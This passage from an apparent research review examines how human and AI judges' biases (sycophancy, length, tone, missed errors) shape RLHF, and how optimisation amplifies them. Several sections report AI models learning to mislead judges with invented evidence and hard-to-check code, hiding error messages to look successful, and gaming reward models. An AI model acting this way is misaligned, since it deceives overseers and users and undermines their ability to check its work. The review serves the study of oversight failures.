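The crowdworkers ranked the three tones in the opposite order from the researchers. The order is uncertain because the researchers checked only about 300 answers across five writing styles, at most about 60 per style. But chance is very unlikely to explain the 22-point gap on authoritative answers. The researchers knew their own hypothesis and acknowledge that their ratings are "not strictly an unbiased set".

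This is better evidence of error than the data on agreement. People may legitimately enjoy a confident tone, but these crowdworkers had to say whether the facts were right. They may have erred partly because their overall impression of an answer affected how they judged its specific qualities. Crowdworkers who were shown an answer to a different question marked it as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge the facts regardless of the question.

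The missed mistakes matter for preference labels too. A separate group rated the overall quality of answers, and factual errors lowered their ratings much less than refusals to answer did. Quality ratings also rose with assertiveness (a correlation of 0.68), though better answers may sound more assertive. These models all date from 2023 or earlier. The size of the effect with current models is unclear, since their mistakes may be rarer but harder to spot.

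### Hard questions and limited time

Sharma and colleagues also tested whether people can recognise a persuasive falsehood. They collected 266 misconceptions and had a model write one paragraph refuting each misconception and one supporting it. To make the false paragraphs convincing, they generated 4,096 versions of each and kept the one that a reward model scored highest. Five crowdworkers then judged each pair and were not allowed to check facts.

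The crowdworkers usually preferred the correction, but less reliably for harder misconceptions. They were not the users who held these beliefs, so they probably had trouble telling true from false rather than wanting to hear agreement. The reference standard is also weaker for the hardest items, because these include more debatable claims, such as that "we are in the midst of a sleep loss epidemic", as well as clear falsehoods, such as that a probability density can never exceed one.

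The reward model used to train Claude 2 scored the false paragraph above the full correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions. Sharma and colleagues also report that it scored the false paragraph higher 95% of the time when the alternative was a bare correction such as "I don't think that's right." The 95% figure is weaker evidence of sycophancy, because the false answer was also far longer and more detailed.

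Judges can make many errors on difficult work without sharing a bias. In *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), practising lawyers compared legal documents that Claude Opus 4.6 had written at three intended levels of quality. They chose the document of higher intended quality only 66.9% of the time. But when the roughly 51 comparisons per task were combined, they ranked the three levels in nearly the intended order, with an average rank correlation of 0.908. Most of the lawyers' errors therefore seem to have been noise, which averages out over more comparisons. The intended order is an imperfect reference, since a model told to write a worse document may not always do so.

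Evidence on time pressure is much weaker because none of these experiments varied how long judges had. The workshop paper *Scalable Oversight by Accounting for Unreliable Feedback* lists limited resources, knowledge gaps and cognitive biases among the causes of unreliable feedback.

Crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' experiment earned £0.60 for each pair of answers they checked, and their median pay was over £13 an hour. At that rate, a crowdworker spends less than three minutes checking two answers for seven kinds of error and rating their quality. This pace probably contributed to the missed mistakes, but measuring how much would require randomly assigning different time limits.

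### Length, formatting and tone

Most of the evidence on style comes from public chatbot rankings. LMSYS's *Does style matter?* (2024) introduced an adjustment called "style control" for votes on Chatbot Arena. An ordinary Bradley–Terry ranking explains each vote by the difference in the two models' strengths. Style control adds terms for differences in style:

log-odds that A beats B = (strength of A − strength of B) + γ × (A's style − B's style)

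The fitted γ measures how much a feature such as length affects the votes, and the adjusted model strengths estimate how the models would compare if their answers had the same style. Length had the largest coefficient, at 0.249, compared with 0.031 for lists, 0.024 for headings and 0.019 for bold text. If one unit is a standard deviation, as is common for normalised features, an answer one standard deviation longer wins about 56% of votes between equally strong models. Adjusting for style moved GPT-4o-mini from 6th place to 11th and Claude 3 Opus from 16th to 10th.

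Scale AI's *SEAL Showdown Technical Report* (2025) found a similar pattern on a different platform with newer models. An answer won 67% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens (word fragments) longer than the other answer, and 20% of the time when it was 2,000 tokens shorter. Adjusting for length alone moved Gemini 2.5 Flash from 5th to 10th place.

Tone also affects people's votes. In 2025, Arena, the organisation that runs Chatbot Arena, analysed votes from the site, using an AI model to classify the tone of each answer. Very positive answers beat neutral ones 64% of the time and negative ones 78% of the time. Very negative answers also beat neutral ones, 54% of the time, perhaps because some users ask chatbots to insult them for fun, and those votes seem to reflect legitimate taste rather than an error.

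None of these rankings can show how much of the effect is error, because the analysts only observed which answers won. LMSYS points out that longer answers may contain better explanations. If they do, adjusting for length would penalise models for being helpful. Scale AI also found that users preferred answers that took longer to load. Few people like waiting, so loading time may partly reflect some quality that the adjustment misses, and the same could be true of length.

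Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, provide some evidence that length is partly a matter of taste. They analysed 29,347 answers that 1,396 people rated for PRISM in 2023, comparing answers to the same prompt. Features such as length and formatting were at least as strongly linked to ratings as text-based measures of the qualities people said they cared about. But people who asked for shorter answers in their written comments gave length less weight in their ratings, and people who asked for longer ones gave it more, which a mistake shared by everyone would not explain. This pattern held even when the request came from an earlier conversation.

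Individual taste probably doesn't explain the whole effect. Personal information improved predictions of people's choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of the whole group improved them by 1.11 points. But most people had only about six conversations in the data, so Chen and colleagues could not estimate individual tastes well.

The clearest test of length as an error used reward models instead of people. *One Bias After Another* (2026) took school-level maths problems with known answers and lengthened solutions without changing their answers. AllenAI-Llama-8B, a reward model, chose the correct solution 81.2% of the time when it was concise and 56.2% when it was verbose. DeBERTa, an older model, did better when the correct solution was verbose (83.7%) than when it was concise (49.5%). Three other reward models did better when the correct solution was concise. Length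 therefore biased all five models, but not in the same direction, so we can't assume that a reward model's length bias matches the preference for longer answers in human votes.

AI judges can also favour length more than people do. In *LFQA-HP-1M* (2026), which compares long answers to questions, GPT-4o disagreed with the human choice 419 times. In 248 of those cases (59%), it picked a longer answer over the more concise one the human preferred. Replacing human judges with AI ones may therefore increase this bias.

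### Measured biases

The sizes in this table use different scales, so they don't show which bias is largest. Where the reference standard is "none", the figure may include legitimate taste or real differences in quality.

| Bias | Measured size | Reference standard | Human labels or reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement with the user (Sharma and colleagues) | Among the strongest of 23 features, each worth at most about 6 points | None | Human labels |
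| Agreement with the user (Bhattacharjee and colleagues) | Gaps of 1.5 to 10.6 points overall; −2.3 to +23.4 for invalid moral claims | AI grader's verdict on the user's claim | Human labels |
| Persuasive falsehoods (Sharma and colleagues) | Preferred to a full correction for 45% of the hardest misconceptions | Researchers' list of misconceptions | Reward model, trained partly on human labels |
| Missed errors in authoritative answers (Hosking and colleagues) | Crowdworkers found errors in 2.2% of answers, researchers in 24.6% | Researchers' own checks | Human labels |
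| Length (LMSYS) | Coefficient of 0.249, against 0.031 or less for each formatting feature | None | Human labels |
| Length (Scale AI) | 67% wins when 2,000 tokens longer, 20% when 2,000 shorter | None | Human labels |
| Very positive tone (Arena) | 64% wins against neutral, 78% against negative | None | Human labels |
| Length (*One Bias After Another*) | Accuracy 25 points lower for verbose correct solutions in one model, 34 points higher in another | Known answers to maths problems | Reward models |
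| Length (*LFQA-HP-1M*) | Longer answer chosen in 59% of disagreements with humans | Human choices | Neither; GPT-4o as judge |

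## What does training do to a small bias?

Some of the biases researchers have measured in human judges shift votes by only a few percentage points. But training keeps making higher-scoring answers more common, so a slight preference among raters can become something the model does nearly every time.

### From 55% of votes to 98% of answers

The hurried raters choose the confident wrong answer over the hedged correct one 55% of the time, so the Bradley–Terry formula scores the wrong answer 0.2 points higher. Suppose the reward model has learned this difference exactly, and that the chatbot gives each kind of answer half the time before preference training.

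Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, analyse the usual training objective, which is to maximise

average score − (1/β) × KL divergence from the starting policy

Here β is the optimisation pressure. The higher it is, the less the chatbot loses by moving away from its starting point. The policy that does best on this objective gives each answer a probability of

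starting probability × exp(β × score) / Z

where Z makes the probabilities add up to one. In the example, training therefore multiplies the odds of a wrong answer by exp(0.2 × β). The table compares this with a chatbot trained on labels from the careful evaluator, who prefers the correct answer 60% of the time.

| Optimisation pressure (β) | Wrong answers after training on hurried raters | Wrong answers after training on the careful evaluator |
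|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 55% | 40% |
| 10 | 88% | 2% |
| 20 | 98% | 0.03% |

At a pressure of 1, the chatbot gives the wrong answer exactly as often as the raters prefer it. At 10, a 15-point difference between the two sets of labels becomes a difference of about 86 points between the two chatbots. More labels from the hurried raters would not help, because the calculation already assumes that the reward model predicts their preferences perfectly.

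Developers can also optimize for the score without further training, by generating several answers and returning the one that scores highest. Suppose half of the model's answers are correct, but every wrong answer outscores every correct one. The best of 8 is then correct only when all 8 are correct, so the user gets a wrong answer 99.6% of the time, even if wrong answers lead by only 0.002 points. With real reward models, scores also vary among correct answers and among wrong ones, which makes the effect less abrupt.

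The result also depends on how often the chatbot gives the wrong answer before training. If it does so only 1% of the time, the same lead raises this to 7% at a pressure of 10 and 36% at a pressure of 20. Under this formula, a chatbot that never gives the wrong answer before training won't give it afterward, however much the raters like that answer.

In *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms*, Gans (2026) reaches a similar view from economics, describing RLHF as an exponential reweighting that can amplify errors in the reward.

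### Which biases training amplifies

The general result covers any behaviour that one can score, such as agreeing with a user's false belief. Let g be 1 if an answer agrees and 0 if it doesn't. Then

change in the frequency of agreement = Cov(g, exp(β × score)) / Z

where the covariance is over answers from the starting policy. The proof takes two steps. The new frequency of agreement is the old policy's average of g × exp(β × score), divided by Z. Subtracting the old frequency leaves the covariance over Z, because Z is itself the average of exp(β × score). In the running example at a pressure of 10, the covariance is 1.61 and Z is 4.22, so wrong answers become 38 points more common.

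Training increases agreement with false beliefs when agreeing answers are overrepresented among high-scoring answers. When optimization pressure is low, it is enough to check whether agreeing answers score higher on average than correcting ones.

Shapira and colleagues trace this gap in average scores to the labels using what they call the mixed-pair bias statistic. Each mixed pair has one answer that agrees with the user's mistake and one that corrects it. The statistic is the log-odds that raters prefer the answer that agrees, averaged over all such pairs. With unlimited labels from raters who follow the Bradley–Terry formula, it equals the gap in average scores, which is 0.2 in the running example.

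If raters follow the formula only roughly, a large enough statistic still guarantees that agreeing answers score higher. If all the choice probabilities lie between 10% and 90%, and the fitted model's predictions for mixed pairs are off by 1 percentage point on average, any statistic above 0.11 is enough. If the predictions are off by 2 points on average, the statistic must be above 0.22, so the hurried raters' 0.2 is too small to guarantee this.

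The effect of training depends on how preferences vary within each kind of answer, as well as on which kind usually wins. Suppose raters prefer nine out of ten agreeing answers over any correction 55% of the time, but the tenth is so clumsy that they prefer it only 5% of the time. The average log-odds of preferring an agreeing answer are then −0.11, and very light training makes agreement slightly rarer. But stronger training removes the clumsy answers and keeps the rest, so agreement rises from 50% to about 52% at a pressure of 1 and to 87% at a pressure of 10. A developer who checked only average scores, or only a lightly trained model, would expect agreement to fall.

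Raters might favour agreement because it seems supportive, or because they share the user's mistake. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that shared mistakes worsen the bias when the same person writes the prompt and judges the answers. The Chatbot Arena votes described earlier fit this conjecture but can't be used to test it.

### How often real reward models favour agreement

To see how common the problem is, Shapira and colleagues took factual questions and added pressure from the user, who either suggested a wrong answer or challenged the chatbot's first answer. For each prompt, they had a model write 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. They then scored all 128 with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, the agreeing answers had the higher average score.

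They also checked whether these scores predict the effect of optimisation. Picking the best of N answers made agreement more common on the prompts where agreement scored higher, and less common on the others. This is a fairly good test of the theory because the scores had been measured on a different model's answers. A chatbot that had gone through reinforcement learning also agreed with users' mistakes more often than the version before it.

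Agreeing with the user is an error in this experiment, because the user is wrong about a fact, but raters may not cause all of that error. The theory assumes unlimited preference data, while real reward models learn from limited data, so some of the 30–40% may be fitting error that more labels would remove.

### A penalty for agreement

Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that stops training from increasing agreement with false beliefs. It subtracts a penalty from every agreeing answer to a prompt that contains such a belief:

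penalty = (1/β) × log(average of exp(β × score) over agreeing answers / the same average over correcting answers)

If this is negative, no penalty is needed. The resulting policy is provably the closest to what ordinary training would have produced, among all policies that keep agreement at or below its starting level.

In the running example, the penalty for confident wrong answers is 0.2 points at any pressure. This cancels the raters' bias exactly, so training doesn't amplify it, and the chatbot still gives the wrong answer half the time instead of 88% of the time. But the penalty doesn't supply the information that the hurried raters failed to give. Training on the careful evaluator's labels at the same pressure would have reduced the rate of wrong answers to 2%.

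The penalty also requires a reliable detector of agreement. Users often imply their views instead of stating them, and it can be hard to tell a neutral answer from a mild endorsement. If the detector makes systematic mistakes, training against it will exploit those mistakes too. The developer also has to know which users are wrong, since the penalty should not apply when the user is right. Shapira and colleagues did not test the penalty, but they cite an earlier experiment in which subtracting an agreement signal reduced sycophancy under best-of-N selection.

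### When a model plays the human

The best-known measurements of overoptimisation concern a different error. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) wanted far more labels than they could afford to buy from people, so they used a reward model with 6 billion parameters, which they called the "gold" model, and treated its scores as the truth. They labelled 100,000 comparisons with it and trained smaller reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90% of them. They then optimised chatbots against the smaller models and measured how the gold score changed.

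The gold score rose at first and later fell, even as the smaller model's score kept rising. If d is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold score follows

d × (a − b × d) for best-of-n selection

d × (a − b × log d) for reinforcement learning

where a sets the early gains and b sets how soon the losses overtake them. For best-of-n selection, the gold score peaks at d = a/(2b). Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for up to 1,000 samples, and it then correctly predicted the results for up to 60,000.

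With the reward model fixed at 12 million parameters, more comparisons led to higher gold scores and less overoptimisation. Below about 2,000 comparisons, the reward models did little better than chance. Using four times as many comparisons improved the gold score substantially, but training on the same comparisons four times did not improve it. The experiments don't show exactly how fast the error falls with more data, and *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) points out that they yield no explicit law for dataset size.

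Gao and colleagues suggest two main reasons for the gap between the scores. The first is noise in the smaller reward model's scores. If an answer's score is its gold score plus independent noise, choosing a high-scoring answer partly means choosing one whose noise happened to be high. For example, if both are normally distributed and the noise has a quarter of the variance of the gold scores, an answer that scores 2 points above average has an expected gold score only 1.6 points above average. Such noise reduces the gain from optimisation but never makes the gold score fall. They attribute the fall mainly to the second reason, that optimised answers become unlike anything in the reward model's training data. If longer answers were better in every comparison in that data, the model may go on rewarding length far past the point where it helps.

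This kind of experiment can't reveal an error floor caused by human bias, because the gold model is used both to label the data and to judge the result. The systematic error is therefore zero by construction, and only sampling and approximation error remain. Gao and colleagues list this as the main limitation of their work. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the second formula also fits methods such as DPO, but it uses GPT-4's preferences as the gold standard, so it can't measure human bias either.

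The curve would also look different if the gold judge were biased. If the hurried raters set the gold score, every additional confident wrong answer would raise it, so the developer would see steady improvement and no downturn that indicated a problem.

Remedies for overoptimisation may not help with bias either. Gao and colleagues estimate that splitting reinforcement learning into k rounds and collecting fresh labels for each adds b × d × log k to the final gold score. Fresh labels help because the judge gets to rate the odd answers that the reward model overrates. If the judge overrates them too, the new labels repeat the error. Stopping early limits the damage from a biased reward, but it also gives up some of the improvement on answers that raters judge accurately. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the usual KL penalty had much the same effect as stopping early, though they warn that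 this may depend on their settings.

### Training that makes judges worse

Testing whether optimisation exploits real people requires human judges and tasks with known answers, and *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) used both. In the reading task, a model chose one of two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five experienced readers, hired online, each had three minutes per question to decide which answer was right, with the passage in front of them. In the programming task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could write and run their own tests.

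The judges assessed answers to 250 questions per task from models before and after RLHF. They didn't know which model had produced an answer, never saw the same question twice, and earned more for correct judgments.

For the reading task, Wen and colleagues used two reward models, one trained on people's verdicts about similar arguments and the other on general Chatbot Arena votes. They had too few human verdicts on programs to train a reward model, so they simulated one by rewarding any program that passed the two simplest tests in the dataset. They chose this rule because people in a pilot study had relied on a few simple tests.

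| Task and reward | Rise in approval | Judges' error rate, before and after | Wrong answers accepted, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on arguments | 6.0 points | 42.9% → 58.5% | 41.0% → 65.1% |
| Reading, Chatbot Arena votes | 9.4 points | 40.8% → 48.2% | 46.7% → 70.2% |
| Programming, simulated verdicts | 14.3 points | 31.3% → 45.7% | 29.6% → 47.9% |

The models' actual accuracy barely improved. The last column covers only questions that both versions of the model got wrong, so the increase can't come from a change in which questions they failed. In the first row, the judges ended up less accurate than random guessing.

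Carelessness alone does not explain the judges' errors. They used the full three minutes on the reading task before and after RLHF, and spent slightly longer on the programs written after it (558 seconds compared with 540). Depending on the set-up, between 71% and 90% of judges made more errors after the models were trained. When Wen and colleagues rewarded models for actual correctness instead, accuracy rose and the models' mistakes misled people far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

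After RLHF, the models supported wrong answers with more convincing invented evidence and more consistent arguments. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed every test that the judges wrote. In one case, a program passed all of the judge's tests but only 26.8% of the full set. The earlier model's program passed 58.3% of the full set but typically failed the first test a judge tried.

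The reading results are better evidence about human bias than the programming results, because the programming reward came from a rule and not from people. They also show that answers the reward models overrated misled new human judges too, which Gao and colleagues' experiments could not show. If the models had exploited only fitting errors in the reward models, the new judges should have seen through those answers. The experiments used small models, with about 7 billion parameters, so the size of the effect may be quite different for current models.

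An estimate of bias made before training can therefore be too low afterwards, even if the judges and their instructions stay the same. Before RLHF, these judges accepted 41–47% of wrong answers on the reading task, and a developer who used that rate to correct for bias after RLHF would have corrected too little. An audit with gold labels needs to include answers from the trained model, and further training may make the audit out of date.

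The problem was also hard to detect from a model's internal activations. Wen and colleagues tried a method based on these activations that had almost perfectly identified faulty code from a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own models, the method did little better than chance.

### Judges who see only part of what happened

The passages in the reading task averaged about 5,000 tokens, far more than most people can read in three minutes, so the judges must have relied heavily on whatever the model quoted. The same problem arises when an AI agent takes thousands of steps and a person sees only a summary or a log.

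*When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies judges who reason well but see only part of what happened. The judge forms a belief about the rest and rates the outcome by its expected value under that belief. The paper proves that if a given course of events always looks the same to the judge, RLHF with unlimited comparisons favours the policy that looks best to the judge, which may not be the best policy.

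One of their examples is an assistant that installs software and can hide error messages. Suppose, for illustration, that the judge values a failure with a visible error at −4 points, a hidden failure at −6, and no attempt at all at 0. If the log is empty, the judge can't tell a hidden failure from no attempt. A judge who thinks the two equally likely values an empty log at −3, which is better than the −4 for a visible error. The assistant therefore learns to hide its errors, although the judge would hate this if they knew. Only a judge who put the chance of a hidden failure above two thirds would prefer the error message.

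Lang and colleagues call this "deceptive inflation", because the assistant gains approval by making the judge overestimate its work. A suspicious judge can cause the opposite problem, "overjustification". If the judge tends to assume that silence means the assistant did nothing, the assistant may produce long logs that the judge doesn't want, to show that it did the work. Lang and colleagues prove that whenever RLHF selects a suboptimal policy over the truly optimal one, the selected policy has at least one of these faults. The result also applies to DPO.

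If the developer knows what the judge believes, they can sometimes work backwards to the judge's values. In the example, a value of −3 for an empty log and a belief of 50% imply that a hidden failure is worth −6. But a successful installation leaves the same log whether or not the assistant had suppressed error messages, so the developer can't tell from the judge's choices how the judge would value each case separately. This is a floor of the two-world kind, and it remains even though the developer knows exactly how the judge thinks.

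Lang and colleagues tested the idea with a simulated judge in four simple cases. Ordinary RLHF failed to find the best policy in any of them, while a version that accounted for the judge's beliefs found it in three. In one of those three, the feedback was still ambiguous according to their theory, and they attributed the success to luck. They also proved that where no ambiguity remains, small enough mistakes about the judge's beliefs cause only small errors in the inferred values.

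### Modelling what the judge believed

No one could write down a judge's beliefs about every possible sequence of events. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, suggest describing beliefs through a smaller set of features, such as whether code works and whether it has a security hole. They assume an output's value is the sum of its features' values. The judge's rating adds up the values of the features the judge believes the output has, which may differ from the features it actually has.

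For example, suppose a judge gives a program 5 points because it works, but misses its security hole. From this rating alone, a learner can't tell whether the judge minds security holes, and might even conclude that they are desirable. Now suppose the judge notices the security hole in a second working program and gives it −3. The learner can infer that a security hole is worth −8, and correct the first program's rating to −3 without being told it was wrong.

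This works under fairly demanding conditions. The developer has to know which features each program really has and which ones the judge believed it had. The judge's beliefs also have to vary enough. In the simplest version, every real combination of features must be a weighted sum of the combinations the judge perceived, with negative weights allowed. If no judge ever notices a certain kind of flaw, the ratings contain no information about how bad it is.

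Lang and Forré prove that the developer can use a richer set of features than the judge's, as long as it can express everything the judge's set can and still leaves no ambiguity. They propose taking this richer set from the internal representations of a capable AI model. A second version of the model would imitate the judge's blind spots, perhaps because it is prompted to think like a typical human evaluator or comes from an earlier stage of training. They call this imitation the most speculative part of the proposal and report no experiments.

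The proposal also requires an AI system that represents flaws its judges can't see. A developer who could read those representations reliably might do better to show the flaws to the judges. The proposal seems most useful when the model represents the flaws but nobody can extract that information in a form people understand.

### How wrong can a model of the judge be?

Every correction of this kind relies on an imperfect model of how people judge. Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, ask whether a slightly wrong model can lead to a badly wrong reward. They study learning from demonstrations, in which people show what to do instead of comparing outputs. They compare the reward inferred under the assumed model with the reward the same data would give under the correct model, which separates the error caused by the wrong model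 from sampling error.

The first result is that, for any task with continuous actions, any dataset and any assumed model of the human, there is a possible human who differs arbitrarily little from the model but whose reward the learner gets badly wrong. The inferred reward parameters differ from the true ones by more than 70% of the largest distance between any two settings the learner considers. If the range of settings is unlimited, the error can be arbitrarily large. This holds even if every recorded action is the one the human was most likely to take.

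The proof relies on a contrived human whose behaviour matches the model almost everywhere but changes sharply at exactly the actions that happen to be in the dataset. Hong and colleagues think such a person is unlikely in practice.

Their second result rules out such sharp changes with a condition called strong log-concavity. Roughly, if raising a reward parameter makes an action less attractive, raising it further can't make the action attractive again. Under this condition,

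average squared error in the reward parameters ≤ (2/c) × average KL divergence between the real human and the model

where c is larger the more sharply behaviour depends on the reward. The bound on the squared error is linear, so halving the divergence halves it. The bound on the error itself falls by only about 29%.

The condition is plausible but not guaranteed. Hong and colleagues give a simple navigation task that violates it, though their experiments are more reassuring. They simulated people who underestimate the role of chance or care too much about immediate rewards, and also collected demonstrations from ten people playing a spacecraft-landing game. In every case, a more accurate model of the human led to a more accurate reward, with no sudden failures. But these tasks were simple, with only one unknown reward parameter, and the results may not carry over to reward models for language,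 which have millions or billions of parameters.

Even when the bound holds, it limits the error in the reward, not the error in the behavior of a system trained on that reward. The hurried raters' bias shifts the score gap by only about 0.6 points, but at a pressure of 20, that shift makes a chatbot wrong 98% of the time.

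## Do models copy their judges' mistakes or learn past them?

With unlimited labels, a flexible enough reward model reproduces its judges' bias exactly. But real training uses limited data and starts from a language model that already contains a lot of information about medicine, arithmetic and good writing. Such a model might learn the rule the judges were trying to apply without learning their mistakes. Researchers disagree about how often this happens.

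### The argument that models learn the mistakes

Eliezer Yudkowsky of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute gives the best-known statement of the pessimistic view in item 20 of *AGI Ruin*, his 2022 list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that human raters make "regular, compactly describable, predictable errors", so the best predictor of their ratings also predicts the errors. The hurried raters' errors fit this description. The rule "raters choose the correct answer unless the other one sounds more confident" is only slightly longer than "raters choose the correct answer", and it predicts their labels much better.

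Yudkowsky adds that perfectly maximising such ratings would kill the raters. This claim depends on how capable the system is and how hard it optimises, so a reader can accept that models learn rater errors without accepting it.

Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, describe the same worry with a thought experiment. An AI system guards a diamond and predicts what a security camera will show. Its developers train a "reporter" to answer questions, such as whether the diamond is still there, using the system's internal calculations. They can train it only on cases that people are able to judge. Two very different reporters would do well on those cases:

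- a direct translator, which answers according to what the system's own calculations imply about the diamond;
- a human simulator, which works out what a person watching the video would conclude.

The two reporters give different answers once a thief swaps the diamond for a convincing fake. If all the training labels are correct, both fit them equally well. But if a labeller is ever fooled, only the human simulator fits that label, so training favours the simulator.

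Christiano and colleagues look for training methods that work even in the worst case, so they reject any method that has a plausible way to fail. They don't estimate how often training would produce a human simulator, and they find it plausible at first sight that a reporter trained on easy cases would answer honestly on hard ones. But ruling out the simulator has proved difficult. One proposal rewards reporters whose answers vary more with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. This makes its answers vary with the state without making them more honest.

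### Networks that tolerate wrong labels

Image classifiers can learn from data in which most of the labels are wrong. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise*, Rolnick, Veit and colleagues (2017) added 100 randomly labelled examples for each correctly labelled picture of a handwritten digit. Since a tenth of random labels are right by chance, a picture of a 3 had about 11 labels of "3" for every 10 of each other digit. The network still recognised 91% of new digits.

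They also tried noise with a pattern. With 20 noisy labels per correct one, they made one wrong digit, such as the one networks most often confuse with the right digit, more common than the other wrong digits. This made little difference until that wrong digit was about as common as the right one. The experiment stopped at a tie, so a wrong digit was never the most common label.

A network that learned the most common label for each kind of picture would have passed all of these tests, but it would have learned the wrong answer if hurried raters had labelled the data. The results therefore concern label noise, which mainly raises the amount of data a learner needs. To reach 90% accuracy, Rolnick and colleagues' network needed about 2,000 correct labels when there were 10 noisy labels for each correct one, and 10,000 when there were 50.

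In *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022) prove that certain networks converge on the best possible classifier despite some wrong labels. The result holds if noise replaces the right label with each wrong one equally often and affects less than (K − 1)/K of the labels, where K is the number of classes. Below that limit, the right label is still the most common one. The limit is 90% for ten digits and 50% for a choice between two answers.

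To test whether a model copies systematic errors, an experimenter needs labels that are usually wrong on some recognisable kind of item, and gold labels without that error to score the model against. To find out why the model does or doesn't copy its judge, the experimenter should also hold the error rate fixed and vary how predictable the errors are. In Rolnick and colleagues' experiments, the chance of a wrong label depended on the digit but not on the individual picture, whereas human raters respond to details of each answer.

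### Weak-to-strong generalisation

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, came much closer to such a test. They worked at OpenAI and wanted to know how people could supervise AI systems more capable than themselves, so they had a small model stand in for the people. They trained the small model on correct answers, had it label new examples, and trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained a copy of the larger model on correct answers, to see how well it could do. Their measure of success is

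performance gap recovered = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor)

where "ceiling" is the accuracy of the copy trained on correct answers. If the supervisor is right 60% of the time, the student 75% and the copy 90%, the student has recovered half of the gap. A student that copied every mistake would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered with ordinary training | Effect of the best remedy |
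|---|---|---|
| 22 language datasets | Often above 50% for the largest students | With the smallest supervisor and largest student, the median rose from about 25% to nearly 80% |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, above 40% when the two models were closer in size | Training a chain of models of increasing size helped, especially for larger students |
| Reward modelling for ChatGPT | About 10%, and almost never above 20% | Additional training on the text of the answers, without the preference labels, added 10–20 points |

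For the language datasets, the remedy was to add a training term that made the student more confident in its own predictions, even where they contradicted the supervisor's. This worked well there because the student's initial prediction was often more accurate than the supervisor's label.

Almost every student beat its supervisor, so models do not simply copy the labels they train on. But the results were worst on reward modelling, the task closest to learning from human preferences. The "correct answers" for that task were also human comparisons, so even a perfect score would have shown only that the student could recover human raters' preferences, including any bias, from a small model's imitation of them.

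Burns and colleagues then checked how much the students copied their supervisors. On reward modelling, when the student was much larger than the supervisor, its accuracy often rose and then fell before it had finished one pass through the data. Stopping at the best point would have raised the share of the gap recovered by about 5 percentage points on reward modelling and 15 on the language datasets, but finding that point requires gold labels. They expect that with unlimited data, an ordinarily trained student would imitate its supervisor perfectly and recover none of the gap.

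The students also agreed with their supervisors more often than the supervisors were right, so they made some of the same mistakes. Some of these shared mistakes weren't copied, because two models can both fail on a hard question even if they learned from correct answers. The best evidence that models can learn past their supervisors' mistakes is that larger students repeated fewer of them than smaller students did, despite having more capacity to learn them.

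### The same error rate with different errors

The most informative experiments on this question are in an appendix to a paper by Burns and colleagues, who trained simple linear classifiers on one model's numerical representation of a set of science questions. The supervisor classifier could use only some of the features and the student classifier could use all of them, so the student could reproduce the supervisor exactly, and it ended up little better than the supervisor.

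They then replaced the supervisor's labels with correct labels and flipped some at random to match the supervisor's error rate. This time, the student became much more accurate than its labels. Finally, they added random flips to the labels of a supervisor that the student could imitate. The student recovered roughly the accuracy that the supervisor had before the flips, removing the noise but keeping the supervisor's own mistakes.

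In a further experiment, Burns and colleagues made copying trivial by adding to every prompt a sentence that gave the supervisor's verdict and asked what the student thought. The average gap recovered fell from about 20% to 0.2%, and from about 80% to about 5% with the confidence term. This is an extreme case, since the student could read the supervisor's answer in both training and testing. But something similar happens when raters favour agreement with the user, because the user's opinion is often in the prompt.

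Two features of the main experiments probably make the results look better than they would be with human judges. Burns and colleagues point out that language models learn from human writing, so they may predict people's mistakes much more easily than those of a small model. The students had also probably seen material similar to the test questions during pretraining. To check the second point, Burns and colleagues had an old image classifier, AlexNet, supervise newer vision models pretrained on unlabeled pictures. AlexNet was right 56.6% of the time, and the best student reached 64.2%, about 42% of the way from AlexNet's accuracy to the student's ceiling. Knowledge learned without labeled answers can therefore help too.

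### What the theory requires

Later theory explains how a student can gain by failing to fit its labels. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) summarises the main result as

student's error ≤ teacher's error − (misfit − ε)

The misfit is the remaining disagreement between the student's predictions and the teacher's labels, and ε is a leftover term. Suppose the teacher's mean squared error is 5, and 4 of that comes from patterns the student cannot express. If the student can express the truth, it learns the truth plus the rest of the teacher's error, so its own error is 1. Work in this area commonly assumes that the student can express the truth, and the result can fail without that assumption.

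*Accuracy Is Not Value* (Li and Cai, 2026) extends this to several teachers. In one example, two sets of teachers have the same average squared error of 5, but a student taught by the first set has an error of 3 and a student taught by the second has an error of 6. The difference depends on whether the student can represent the teachers' largest error. A developer who picks judges only for their accuracy may therefore not get the most accurate model.

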